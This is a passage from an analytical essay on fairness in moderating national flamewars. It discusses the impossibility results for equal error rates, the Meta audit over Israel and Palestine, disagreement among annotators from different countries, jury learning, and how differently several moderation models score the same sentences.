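The share of rule-abiding comments wrongly removed is 0.1/0.9 × 0.36/0.64 × 0.8 for A and 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 for B, both of which equal 0.05. If p, the share of comments that break the rule, differs between the sides and the moderator makes any wrongful removals, it can't have the same precision and the same error rates for both.

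The equation came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be labelled high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. The company that makes COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were accurate. In the data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, and Chouldechova showed that when the rates differ like this, an equally reliable label must have unequal error rates.

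Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for systems that give probabilities and not just verdicts. The example is enough to show why it holds. Suppose the moderator gives each comment a probability of breaking the rule, and that its probabilities are reliable on each side, so that 70 percent of the comments it scores at 0.7 really are violations. The average score for each side must then equal that side's violation rate, 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. Now require that violations get the same average score, v, on both sides, and that harmless comments get the same average score, h. This gives two equations:

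0.1v + 0.9h = 0.1

0.2v + 0.8h = 0.2

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives v − h = 1. Since scores run from 0 to 1, every violation must score 1 and every harmless comment 0. So the three requirements can all hold only if the moderator never makes a mistake or the two sides break the rule equally often.

Settling for near-equality doesn't help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can almost meet all three conditions only if it is almost perfect or the groups break the rules at almost equal rates. Their theorems apply to human decision-makers as well as software, so a platform can't avoid the problem by going back to human reviewers.

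A moderator can still enforce a rule evenly. The one in the example easily achieves equal error rates, but it can't produce a set of statistics in which neither side finds a grievance.

### "They remove more of our posts"

The commonest accusation of bias in a flamewar is that the moderator removes more of one side's posts. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The platform removes a larger share of our posts than of theirs.
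2. Both sides break the rule equally often.
3. If both sides break the rule equally often and ours loses a larger share of its posts, the moderator's mistakes fall unequally.
4. A moderator whose mistakes fall unequally is biased.

People normally state only the first premise before drawing the conclusion, and even that premise is harder to establish than it looks. Screenshots show that posts were removed, but not what share of posts were removed. BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content in May 2021, after adjusting for the number of speakers of each language in Israel and Palestine. But this adjustment compares removals per user, not per post. If Palestinians were posting more than usual that month, a moderator with constant error rates would have removed more posts per Palestinian user.

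The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is often false. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four co-authors published in *Nature*. It followed 9,000 Twitter users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020. Half had posted one supporting Donald Trump and half one supporting Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group. The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites, so a politically neutral policy against misinformation would have produced unequal suspensions. The researchers didn't know why Twitter had suspended each account, and said their analysis couldn't rule out bias. They claimed only that unequal suspensions are not enough to prove it.

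*Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2020) tested whether comments under left-leaning and right-leaning YouTube videos were removed at equal rates, and whether they were treated equally when they were alike in hate speech and extremeness. After controlling for those two factors, the study found that comments on both sides were equally likely to be removed. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that some political spaces contain more toxic material, which can lead to more removals of conservative content.

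The weak point of the YouTube study is its choice of controls. If the platform's rules forbid hate speech but allow extreme opinions, controlling for extremeness could hide a real bias against people who hold those opinions. Someone auditing the moderation of a flamewar would likewise have to decide whether to control for, say, support for annexing territory. The study also sorted comments by the video's politics rather than the commenter's, and it predates the current moderator models.

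Neither study concerns nations, but the reason for doubting equal violation rates applies to them too. One side may have buried people last week, be outnumbered in the thread, or have younger users. The side that breaks the rules more often can also change from one crisis to the next, so a finding from the last war is poor evidence about this one.

The third premise is arithmetically correct, because if violation rates are equal and removal rates are not, error rates must differ somewhere in the process. But the errors may happen before a moderator sees any posts. In May 2021 Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, and BSR found that, partly for this reason, Meta flagged potentially violating Arabic posts at much higher rates than Hebrew ones. A reviewer who judged every flagged post correctly would still have removed a larger share of the Arabic violations.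 Organised reporting by users can have a similar effect.

Whether to accept the fourth premise depends on what "biased" means. BSR found no sign that anyone at Meta meant to favour either side, but it did find what it called unintentional bias. For example, Meta's detection software was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. BSR separately blamed a lack of oversight for an outsourced worker's addition of #AlAqsa to a block list. The worker had copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, and the block hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, from search results. These errors could happen without any dislike of Palestinians, so a user can say that enforcement was uneven without the evidence about motives that an accusation of favouritism needs.

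### Who counted the violations?

A platform that answers a complaint of bias with "your side breaks the rules more" assumes that whoever counted the violations treated both sides the same way. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* puts the objection well: "misinformation" is a vague and contested category that can easily serve as cover for bias against particular opinions.

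Mosleh and colleagues had anticipated this. Besides eight professional fact-checkers, they had 970 ordinary Americans, balanced between the parties, rate the news sites. Even when only Republicans' ratings counted, the Trump group still shared more links to sites rated untrustworthy.

*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) uses Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write corrections to posts. A correction appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Among posts with such corrections, 2.3 times as many came from Republicans as from Democrats. Republicans didn't post more overall, since Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample. The gap was also larger when only notes with cross-party support were counted, which is evidence against the explanation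 that hostile Democrats caused it by writing most of the notes.

That is a good answer for American party politics, but it is much less reassuring for two nations at war, because there may be few posts that raters from both sides would condemn. An auditor could count only those posts, but would then learn nothing about how the moderator handles the rest, which will draw most of the accusations of bias.

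In the thousand-comment example, biased labels could hide uneven enforcement. Suppose that only 100 of B's comments really broke the rule, the same number as A's, and that the annotators wrongly marked another 100, perhaps because they mistook accusations against an army for insults to a people. The moderator learned from similar labels and removes 80 percent of those comments too. An audit that relies on the annotators will find the figures in the table and report equal error rates. In fact, the moderator has wrongly removed 120 of B's 900 harmless comments, or 13 percent, compared with 5 percent of A's. B's users were right to complain, and the audit missed the problem because its labels contained the same mistake as the moderator's decisions.

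Chouldechova gives a similar warning about crime. Researchers see only the offences for which police catch someone, so if police catch offenders from one group more often, a fairness test built on those records may mislead. Content moderation has a further difficulty because reasonable people disagree about which posts break the rule.

For real conflicts, there is often no count of violations, even a slanted one. BSR had no data on how common violations were in Israel or Palestine, so it did not try to say what the removal rates should have been. It recommended that Meta track how much of the content on its platforms attacks each protected group. In December 2025, in its final update on the audit, Meta said it would take no further action on this because of limited resources and other priorities. Meta did act on some of the causes of error. Since November 2024, a new system has sent Arabic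 posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect, which may well have reduced mistakes. But without violation rates, outsiders can't tell how much of any remaining gap in removals is due to bias.

### When trading places changes the meaning

A tester can check swap symmetry without knowing how often each side breaks the rule, by changing the names and comparing the verdicts. But changing the names sometimes changes which verdict is right. Garg and colleagues call these cases asymmetric counterfactuals, and give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult, so a classifier that scored them alike would get one of them wrong.

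Such pairs are common in national disputes. In the summer of 2022, when Russian troops held the Ukrainian city of Kherson, a user might have posted "Russians, get out of Kherson", with the obvious meaning that an army should leave. If the nations are swapped, the post becomes "Ukrainians, get out of Kherson", which tells the residents to leave their own city. Under a rule against calling for people's exclusion by nationality, the original could stay up, but the swapped version should probably come down.

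A supporter of the annexation would object that Russians are at home in Kherson, and that treating the two posts differently accepts Ukraine's account of the war. The objection is partly valid as a point about testing, because an auditor who excuses every mismatched pair by saying the situations are different can excuse any bias. It's safer to rewrite the pair so that the target is explicit. "Russian soldiers, get out of Kherson" and "Ukrainian soldiers, get out of Kherson" both address an army, and a moderator has no reason to treat them differently under that rule.

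Slurs are harder to rewrite. The Oversight Board's *Armenians in Azerbaijan* concerns a Russian-language post from November 2020, during the war over Nagorno-Karabakh. The user claimed that Armenians had built Baku and called Azerbaijanis "taziks". The word means "wash bowls" and puns on "aziks", a derogatory name for Azerbaijanis that was on Facebook's internal slur list. The user had put full stops between the letters, apparently to get past the software. Facebook removed the post, and the Board upheld the removal, with some members dissenting.

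If a tester swaps the two nations in that post, an Azerbaijani calls Armenians wash bowls. The pun no longer works, and the insult is rude but mostly baffling, so a moderator could reasonably give a different verdict. To make a fair pair, the tester would have to find an equally offensive word for Armenians, and there is no neutral way to compare how offensive the two slurs are. People who know both languages can make a decent guess, and they should do so before they see the model's verdicts.

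Whether a moderator should treat two accusations of atrocities alike depends on the policy prompt. "Russian soldiers murdered civilians in Bucha" is true. "Ukrainian soldiers murdered civilians in Bucha" is false, and it shifts the blame for a real massacre onto the victims' own army. Under a rule against insulting people for their nationality, both posts can stay because they accuse soldiers of particular acts, so a model that removes only one is enforcing the rule unevenly. Under a rule against denying atrocities, only the false post should come down, so removing just that one is not evidence of bias.

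Research on other tasks suggests the same. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that people who study fairness in language models have focused too much on treating groups identically, partly because that is so easy to measure. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) adds that models forced to treat groups identically may make serious factual errors. It suggests that models often do badly where groups really differ because of "fairness heuristic substitution", a term based on the psychological idea of answering an easy question in place of a hard one. Neither paper tests moderation verdicts, but an auditor can make the same substitution by checking whether two posts got the same verdict, which is much easier than checking whether both got the right one.

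*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) found that four published benchmarks for stereotyping in language software often failed to say clearly what they were measuring and rested on unstated assumptions. A test that uses pairs of texts differing only in the group named should state its assumption that both versions deserve the same verdict. Garg and colleagues suggest concentrating on harmless texts as a rough shortcut. "My grandmother was Greek" is still harmless if "Greek" is changed to "Turkish", but an insult may depend on a stereotype applied to only one group.

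A moderator can pass every fair swap and still be uneven in practice. Suppose a model recognises "nation of thieves" as an insult but overlooks "nation of liars", whichever nation is named. It has perfect swap symmetry, but it will always remove the Greek user's "nation of thieves" and never the Turkish user's "nation of liars". Conversely, a model might correctly judge every comment that people in the thread actually write and still fail on swapped versions that nobody there would post.

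Meeting one standard can violate the other. Chouldechova notes that a system can balance its error rates by using a different cut-off score for each group. A platform might, for example, remove insults against Greeks at a score of 0.7 and insults against Turks at 0.8. The error rates might then be equal, but if two otherwise identical insults both scored 0.75, the platform would remove the one against Greeks and keep the one against Turks.

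### Choosing a standard

The rule should be checked first, because every other measure relies on it. Before testing a model, a moderation team could show the policy prompt to people from both nations and ask them to mark any sentence they couldn't apply without conceding something about the conflict. This will catch loaded words such as "invasion", but not rules that are neutrally worded and uneven in effect, such as Meta's ban on praising dangerous organisations. BSR pointed out that the ban had no exception for praising them as governments, and Hamas governed Gaza. A Gazan who thanked the authorities for mending a road therefore risked breaking the rule, while an Israeli who thanked the city council did not.

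Swap symmetry is most useful for finding out whether a nation's name affects the verdict. Testing it takes little effort, and anyone with access to the model can do so without waiting for the platform to release data. A moderator that removes "Greeks are thieves" but keeps "Turks are thieves" under the same rule is at fault, regardless of how often either side misbehaves.

Equal error rates come closest to what a platform owes its users, because someone who has broken no rule should run the same risk of removal whichever country they support. Wrongful removals and missed violations should be counted separately, because wrongful removals hurt the side that wrote the posts, while missed violations hurt the side the posts insult. The comparison should also include penalties. According to BSR, wrongful removals in May 2021 left some users with strikes that made their later posts less visible,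 and users who never appealed kept the strikes.

Equal removal rates are a poor target because reaching them can mean deleting harmless posts from the better-behaved side or leaving up insults from the other. Comparing the rates can still help detect problems. If one side's removals double in the week a platform changes models, while the argument stays much the same, someone should read a sample of that week's removed posts to find out why.

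## When people disagree about the right verdict

To count a moderator's mistakes, a platform has to know the correct verdict on each post. In practice, that verdict is usually whatever a few annotators decided. If a Greek Cypriot and a Turkish Cypriot label the argument over Famagusta, they will probably agree about "nation of thieves" and disagree about "Settlers, go back to Anatolia". The moderator's measured error rate therefore depends partly on whose labels the platform uses.

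### How posts get their labels

*Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) used a typical procedure to label 10,193 tweets in English, Urdu and Spanish. Three native speakers of each language, all postgraduate computer science students, independently marked tweets as hateful or not, using a shared guideline. They met from time to time to resolve discrepancies. Each tweet's final label was the one that at least two of the three had chosen. Developers train models on labels like these, and testers score models against them.

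The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of posts to which two annotators gave the same label. It makes them look better than they are, because most posts are harmless and even two people labelling at random would often both say "no violation". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose Eleni, a Greek Cypriot, and Mehmet, a Turkish Cypriot, label the same 100 comments.

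| | Mehmet: violation | Mehmet: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Eleni: violation | 10 | 20 |
| Eleni: no violation | 10 | 60 |

Eleni and Mehmet agree on 70 of 100 comments. Eleni marks 30 percent of comments as violations and Mehmet marks 20 percent. If their labels were unrelated, they would both say "violation" 6 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.2) and both say "no violation" 56 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.8), so they would agree 62 percent of the time by chance. Kappa measures where their agreement falls between chance (0) and perfect agreement (1). Here it is (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.21.

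The kappa of 0.21 doesn't show what Eleni and Mehmet disagreed about. The 20 comments that only Eleni marked might all insult Greeks, and the 10 that only Mehmet marked might all insult Turks. Or the 30 comments might be a random mixture, which would suggest carelessness.

A majority vote hides disagreement among annotators because the finished dataset keeps only the winning label. Suppose Greek and Turkish annotators split along national lines over a post, and the platform picks five annotators at random to label it. If 60 percent of its annotators are Greek and the rest are Turkish, Greeks will form the majority on 68 percent of such panels. If 80 percent are Greek, that rises to 94 percent, and Turkish annotators, a fifth of the workforce, decide only 6 percent of the disputed labels.

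Training a model on everyone's separate labels instead of the majority vote doesn't solve the problem. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a model still makes the fewest errors by imitating the largest group. The paper cites a toxicity classifier that scored 0.95 against majority labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. The classifier's score fell to 0.73 when researchers also took account of annotators outside the majority.

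### Five countries label the same posts

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, tested how much an annotator's country affects whether they mark a post as hate. Their dataset, CREHate, has 1,580 English posts, of which 980 came from an existing, mostly American collection. The researchers found the other 600 on Reddit and YouTube by searching for words that people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa had linked to hatred in their own countries. Five annotators from each of those countries and five from the United States then marked every post as hate or not, and the majority in each group of five set that country's label.

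The panels from all five countries gave the same label to 56.2 percent of the posts and disagreed on the other 692. The Australian and British panels agreed most often, on 83.7 percent of posts, and the Singaporean and South African panels least often, on 74.0 percent. In one post from Singapore, the writer complained that Malays had a "holier than thou" attitude. The Australian and British panels labelled the post hate, but the Singaporean panel didn't.

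Nationality explains less of the disagreement than those figures suggest. Any two panels of five people will sometimes disagree, so the researchers also drew pairs of panels at random from each post's 25 annotators, ignoring their countries. These panels agreed on about 81 percent of posts, compared with 78.8 percent for the average pair of countries. On average, then, nationality added about two percentage points to the roughly 19 percent disagreement between random panels. For Singapore and South Africa the gap was seven points, far more than chance would produce.

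Two of the researchers then read 400 of the disputed posts to work out why people had disagreed. They attributed 44.3 percent of the disagreements to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5 percent to subjectivity, such as an annotator's own views on a divisive topic. One of their examples of personal views, an Australian comment accusing an Irish person of supporting the IRA killers of two Australian civilians, could have come from a national flamewar.

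CREHate also found that GPT-4, an old model by now, agreed more with American annotators than with Singaporean ones, matching the American labels on 80.6 percent of posts and the Singaporean labels on 74.7 percent. The gap remained on posts where a country's own annotators were unanimous (95.3 against 87.1 percent), so greater disagreement among Singaporeans doesn't fully explain it. Asking the model whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" didn't help. Newer models may do better, but a platform can't assume that naming a country in the policy prompt will make the model judge as people there would.

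None of the five countries is in a conflict with another, so annotators from rival nations might well disagree more.

### Who holds power, and what counts as antisemitism

People with local knowledge can still disagree. Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022), in *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, asked 13 fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya to collect and label hostile posts from their own countries. The two Kenyans disagreed about whether the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin are ethnic minorities. One said they are, because most other ethnic groups side against them. The other objected that they are the two most populous groups in Kenya and hold many powerful positions.

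The team agreed on a new label, "large ethnic group", and the annotators rechecked every post the change might affect. This was a sensible fix for the list of targets, but the argument about power could easily return, because the project's most serious category, "dangerous" speech, applies only if the target is historically disadvantaged. An annotator who thinks the Kikuyu run the country might not label a call to attack them "dangerous".

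Across the four countries, annotators agreed much more on whom a post attacked (kappa = 0.69) than on how serious the attack was (kappa = 0.23). The second figure is low partly because the collection contained no harmless posts, which would have been easy to agree on. But severity determines whether a post comes down, so judging it is closer to a moderator's job than naming the target.

In *Annotating Antisemitic Online Content. Towards an Applicable Definition of Antisemitism*, Jikeli, Cavar and Miehling (2019) had pairs of annotators label random tweets from 2018. They used the working definition of antisemitism from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental organisation, with detailed notes of their own. Among 172 tweets containing "Jew" or a longer word that starts with it, one annotator found 31 that were antisemitic or probably antisemitic, and the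 other found 21. Among 247 tweets containing "Israel", the counts were 31 and 23. The second pair's totals are slightly closer, but the researchers report larger discrepancies between those two annotators, which is possible because two people can mark similar numbers of tweets without marking the same ones.

Many of the disagreements had mundane causes. One tweet linked to a Syrian news article whose author wrote that the media were reading from "the Israeli script". One annotator judged the tweet antisemitic, while the other apparently did not open the link. Disputes about the definition were rare because the team had resolved them in trial rounds and added the answers to its notes.

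Agreement under a definition doesn't make the definition neutral. Both annotators labelled as antisemitic a tweet from the BDS movement, which campaigns for boycotts of Israel. The tweet linked to a video in which a former UN official called Israel an apartheid state and, according to the researchers, called for it to cease to exist. The IHRA definition lists the claim that "a State of Israel is a racist endeavor" as an example of antisemitism. People in threads on Israel fight about whether such claims are antisemitic or legitimate political criticism, and two annotators who both follow the IHRA definition can agree perfectly without settling that dispute. Jikeli and colleagues did let annotators record when they disagreed with the definition, a simple precaution that other projects could copy.

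### Guessing what offends the other side

A platform might try to avoid national loyalties by hiring outsiders to judge what each side would find insulting. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) tested something similar with American political groups in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*. They took 2,310 comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, including 600 that mentioned guns and 600 that mentioned abortion. About 20 people labelled each comment, including at least six Republicans, six Democrats and six independents. Annotators said whether the comment offended them and whether they thought it would offend people in the other two groups, a prediction the researchers call vicarious offence.

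The kappas below compare the majority answers of different groups.

| Comparison | General politics | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| What offends Republicans and what offends Democrats | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Republicans' guesses about Democrats and Democrats' own answers | 0.38 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Independents' guesses about Democrats and Democrats' own answers | 0.46 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Republicans' and independents' guesses about Democrats | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

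On abortion, Republicans and independents agreed fairly well about what would offend Democrats, but their guesses were no better than chance. A platform that hired only Republicans and independents would get a respectable kappa and might conclude that its labels were reliable. Swedish annotators judging what insults Turks could likewise agree because they all share the same wrong idea.

On guns, agreement was near zero between every pair of groups, including Democrats and independents, so hostility between the parties is probably not the whole explanation. A comment can also offend people without breaking a rule, and in the general sample Democrats and Republicans each wanted to ban only 23 percent of the comments they had found offensive. People applying a clear rule might therefore agree more than these kappas suggest.

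### Ten countries react to one hateful post

People who understand a post the same way can still want different things done about it. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post that called its targets "filthy animals" and demanded their punishment. They based the wording on an example from X's rules. The post attacked someone for their skin colour or ethnicity, their gender, or their sexual orientation, chosen at random. Participants could choose to leave the post alone, add a warning label, show it to fewer users, remove it or suspend the account.

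Overall, 72.4 percent chose removal or suspension, but the share ranged from 56.1 percent in the United States to 82.1 percent in France. It varied much less by target, from 74.2 percent when the post attacked ethnicity to 71.9 percent for sexual orientation and 69.2 percent for gender.

Before seeing the post, people placed themselves on a scale from free speech to protection from harm. In every country, their answers predicted what they wanted done about the post. Support for removal or suspension differed between people near the two ends of the scale by 11 percentage points in Slovakia and by 30 in Sweden and the United States. Political ideology predicted people's preferences less reliably, since it made no clear difference in Slovakia or South Africa.

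The post was about as unambiguous as hate speech gets, so a clearer description of it wouldn't have made these people agree. But people can differ in strictness and still enforce rules evenly. A panel of French annotators might remove more insults than an American panel and still treat Greeks and Turks alike. The researchers avoided naming particular groups or showing who wrote the post, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people become more lenient when their own side does the insulting.

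### Annotators from two sides of a war

No study seems to have had annotators from two warring nations apply one platform's rule to the same posts. The closest research either uses annotators from only one side or doesn't compare the two sides.

*Who Should Set the Standards?* collected 448 Arabic posts that users said Facebook had removed, most of them about Israel and Palestine. Ten Arab annotators judged each one. About 60 percent of them thought the posts broke none of Facebook's rules, and 71 percent would have left the posts up. The figures show a wide gap between Facebook's decisions and the judgement of many Arab readers, but they don't estimate how often Facebook was wrong, because the posts came from volunteers, many of whom probably felt unfairly treated, and the study had no comparison group of Israelis.

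Zaghouani, Jarrar and colleagues (2024) organised a contest, described in *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives*, in which 16 teams wrote their own guidelines and labelled Facebook posts about the war in Gaza as biased against Israel, against Palestine, against both or against neither. Agreement, measured by kappa, averaged about 0.23 higher between members of the same team than between members of different teams. Guidelines and a shared background apparently helped teammates agree with each other, but the teams still disagreed widely. Spotting bias in news is a different task from enforcing a rule, but the result is still relevant to moderation.

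*Sina at FigNews 2024* (2024) describes a team whose annotators were law and IT students at Birzeit University in the West Bank. Their agreement with each other (a kappa of 0.61) was the third highest in the contest, but that doesn't show whether Israeli law students would have chosen the same labels.

Recruiters can easily confuse coders' knowledge of a conflict with their loyalties in it. In the India–Pakistan study, Khare and colleagues asked for coders who could read Hindi or Urdu as well as English and who knew South Asian politics. Those requirements make coders more likely to understand the posts, but they don't ensure that the coders are balanced between the two sides.

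### Mistakes, vague rules and conflicting values

Better guidelines can fix some disagreements and only conceal others, so it helps to know the cause. Some disagreement is noise, meaning that the annotator would change the label after a second look, perhaps because they had skipped a link or misread a quotation. Training, rest breaks and practical instructions in the guidelines, such as "open every link", can reduce it. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of test sentences in Southeast Asian languages, had its annotators discuss groups of sentences that had caused a lot of disagreement, to find out whether someone had made a mistake, the grammar was bad, or the sentence meant different things in different social settings.

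Other disagreements arise because the rule is ambiguous. Two careful annotators might disagree over "Turkish soldiers are rapists" because the rule doesn't specify whether soldiers count as an institution or as people. One added sentence could settle the question, and better guidelines help most in cases like this. They can also help when the post itself is ambiguous. Annotators can't learn from a guideline whether a stranger was being sarcastic, but guidelines can include a default of leaving the post up when annotators are unsure.

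Some disagreements are real conflicts of values. One annotator may believe that denying a massacre is an attack on the victims' people, and another that banning the denial would enforce one nation's version of history. Both have read the post carefully and understand the policy. A longer guideline can make them give the same answer, and kappa will rise, but only because the platform has chosen one annotator's values over the other's.

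Discussion helps to tell these causes apart. If annotators explain their labels to each other and most of the disagreement disappears, it probably came from noise or ambiguity. If they understand each other and still split by nationality, the platform has a conflict of values that training is unlikely to remove.

### Keeping every label

A platform could keep every annotator's label instead of recording only the majority label. It could then train a model to predict what share of annotators would call a post a violation, and send posts with a predicted share between, say, 30 and 70 percent to a human moderator.

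Gordon and colleagues argue that the system's builders need to know who disagrees, not just how many. A predicted share of 50 percent might mean that people on both sides are unsure, or that every Greek says yes and every Turk says no. The platform would therefore have to record which side each annotator comes from.

Those records also allow a test that doesn't require a correct answer. The tester uses only the posts on which most Greek annotators disagree with most Turkish annotators. Since there are just two possible verdicts, the moderator model's verdict on each post must match one group's majority. If it matches the Greek majority 80 percent of the time, the model's readings are closer to those of the Greek annotators. The tester should check insults against Greeks and insults against Turks separately, because a strict model would also match the Greek annotators if they were stricter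 about everything.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning, a four-step method developed by Gordon and colleagues, requires the people who run a moderation system to state whose judgement counts.

1. A model learns to predict how each individual annotator would label a new comment. It uses the text, the annotator's earlier labels and the groups the annotator belongs to, much as a streaming service predicts how a viewer will rate a film.
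2. The moderators allot seats on a jury, for example six to Greeks and six to Turks.
3. The program fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators from those groups, predicts each one's label, and combines the predictions into a verdict.
4. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and returns the verdict of the median jury, so that a few odd jurors can't decide the result.

The researchers tried this on 107,620 comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. The researchers then asked moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar sites to design juries, and analysed 16 of them. The share of non-white members on these juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's annotators. The juries'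 verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on 14 percent of comments.

The program can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict. In a flamewar, that may be more useful than the verdict itself. If replacing one Greek juror with a Turkish one would keep a comment from being removed, the verdict depends heavily on how the moderators divided the seats.

Someone still has to decide how many jury seats each group gets. Equal numbers of Greeks and Turks may not be enough for a thread about Cyprus, which should presumably have Cypriots on the jury too. People within a group also disagree. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) studies reclaimed slurs and the varied attitudes within the communities they target. Jury learning allows for this variation by modelling individuals rather than whole groups. But it predicts jurors' verdicts from old labels, and people's views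 of an insult may change quickly after an attack.

### Requiring both sides to agree

A jury of six Greeks and six Turks can still remove a post if all six Turks and only one Greek vote to remove it. To prevent that, a platform could require that most annotators on each side think the post broke the rule. Gordon and colleagues mention parliaments with two chambers as a way to protect minorities from majorities. X's Community Notes already requires agreement between people who usually disagree.

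Suppose nine of ten Turkish annotators and three of ten Greek annotators vote to remove a post. The post comes down if all the votes are counted together, 12 to 8, but stays up if removal requires a majority in each group.

If a post comes down only when both sides agree that it broke the rule, neither nation can veto criticism of itself. Turkish annotators could call every mention of the 1974 invasion an insult, but they couldn't remove those posts unless most of the Greek annotators agreed. The same limit would apply to Greek annotators who objected to every mention of attacks on Turkish Cypriots. National vetoes would be a serious problem if a post needed approval from both sides to stay up.

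If the platform removes a post only when annotators from both nations call it an insult, each nation can veto the removal of its own users' insults, and a more partisan side will use that veto more. Suppose annotators from sides A and B each recognise 95 percent of the insults against their own nation, but A's annotators recognise 80 percent of the insults written by their own side and B's recognise only 50 percent. If the two panels judge independently, the platform will remove 76 percent of the insults written by A's users (0.95 × 0.80) but only 47.5 percent of those written by B's (0.95 × 0.50), because A's annotators were more honest about their own side.

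A platform can reduce this unfairness by including test posts, such as the same crude insult aimed at each nation, and dropping annotators who condemn only one version. It should also ask annotators whether a post breaks the written rule, not whether it is offensive or deserves removal. People can sometimes answer that question against their own preferences. In *Who Should Set the Standards?*, more annotators wanted the posts left up than thought the posts complied with Facebook's rules, so some must have accepted that a post broke a rule even though they wouldn't have removed it.

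Credible threats need a separate process, because a platform can't wait for rival nations to agree before it removes a call to kill civilians. For ordinary insults, the platform could respond to a split vote with a warning label or human review. The method will probably work worst in wartime, when abuse increases and the two sides agree on very little.

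## Whether the same post gets the same verdict twice

Human annotators disagree with each other, and a moderator model can also give different verdicts on the same post. It might remove "nation of thieves" at noon and keep the same words an hour later. A moderator is consistent if it always gives a post the same verdict under the same rule.

A consistent moderator may still be wrong or unfair. One that removes every insult against Greeks and keeps every insult against Turks is consistent but badly biased. A moderator that decides each post by coin toss treats both nations equally on average, since they face the same error rates, but nobody can predict its verdict on a particular post.

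One measure of inconsistency is the flip rate, the chance that two runs on the same post give different verdicts. If a model removes a post with probability p, then

flip rate = 2 × p × (1 − p).

A post that a model removes nine times in ten has a flip rate of 18 percent, and one that it removes half the time has a flip rate of 50 percent. A model's average flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many borderline posts the testers include.

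A verdict can also change when the platform switches models or rewords its policy prompt, or when the developer updates the model.

### Seven systems, one set of sentences

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave identical text to seven systems. Two were moderation services, one from OpenAI and one from the French company Mistral, four were general-purpose models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and the last was Perspective.

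The researchers built the text from interchangeable parts. Each hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", followed by the name of one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase. Most also included a call to exclude or harm the group. The researchers generated 958,500 hateful sentences this way and added about 380,000 positive and neutral ones.

Each of the seven systems scored the sentences from 0 to 1 for hate speech. On the hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. The systems' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. Attacks on "woke people", for example, averaged 0.943 from Mistral's service and 0.417 from OpenAI's.

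Platforms act on verdicts, though, and two systems can reach different verdicts from the same score. Mistral's service flagged text scoring above 0.629, while OpenAI's cut-off appeared to be about 0.40, so a score of 0.5 was a violation on OpenAI's service but not on Mistral's. Fasching and Lelkes also treat a wide spread of scores within one system as a sign of inconsistency. That seems too harsh, because the sentences ranged from bare insults to explicit calls for harm, and a good system should score those differently.

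The systems gave very different scores to friendly sentences that contained slurs, such as one calling all members of a group "great people" but naming the group with a slur. When the slurs were racial, especially against Black people, Claude's scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 and those of OpenAI's service from 0.018 to 0.142. Claude apparently gave most weight to the slur, and OpenAI's service to the friendly sentiment. Either approach is defensible, since the writer might be sincere or sarcastic. But if someone posted "I love my tazik friends" during a quarrel over Nagorno-Karabakh, one site could remove it while another with the same rule left it up.

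The systems also disagreed about praise for political extremists. Positive sentences about "alt-right members" received an average score of 0.957 from Mistral's service and 0.000 from GPT-4o. Praise for a nationalist militia might well produce similar disagreement.

The study tested now-old models on artificial English sentences, and none of its 12 group categories was nationality. The researchers deliberately gave the models no definition of hate speech, so the scores reflect each system's default standard. Giving every system the same policy prompt might bring their scores closer together.

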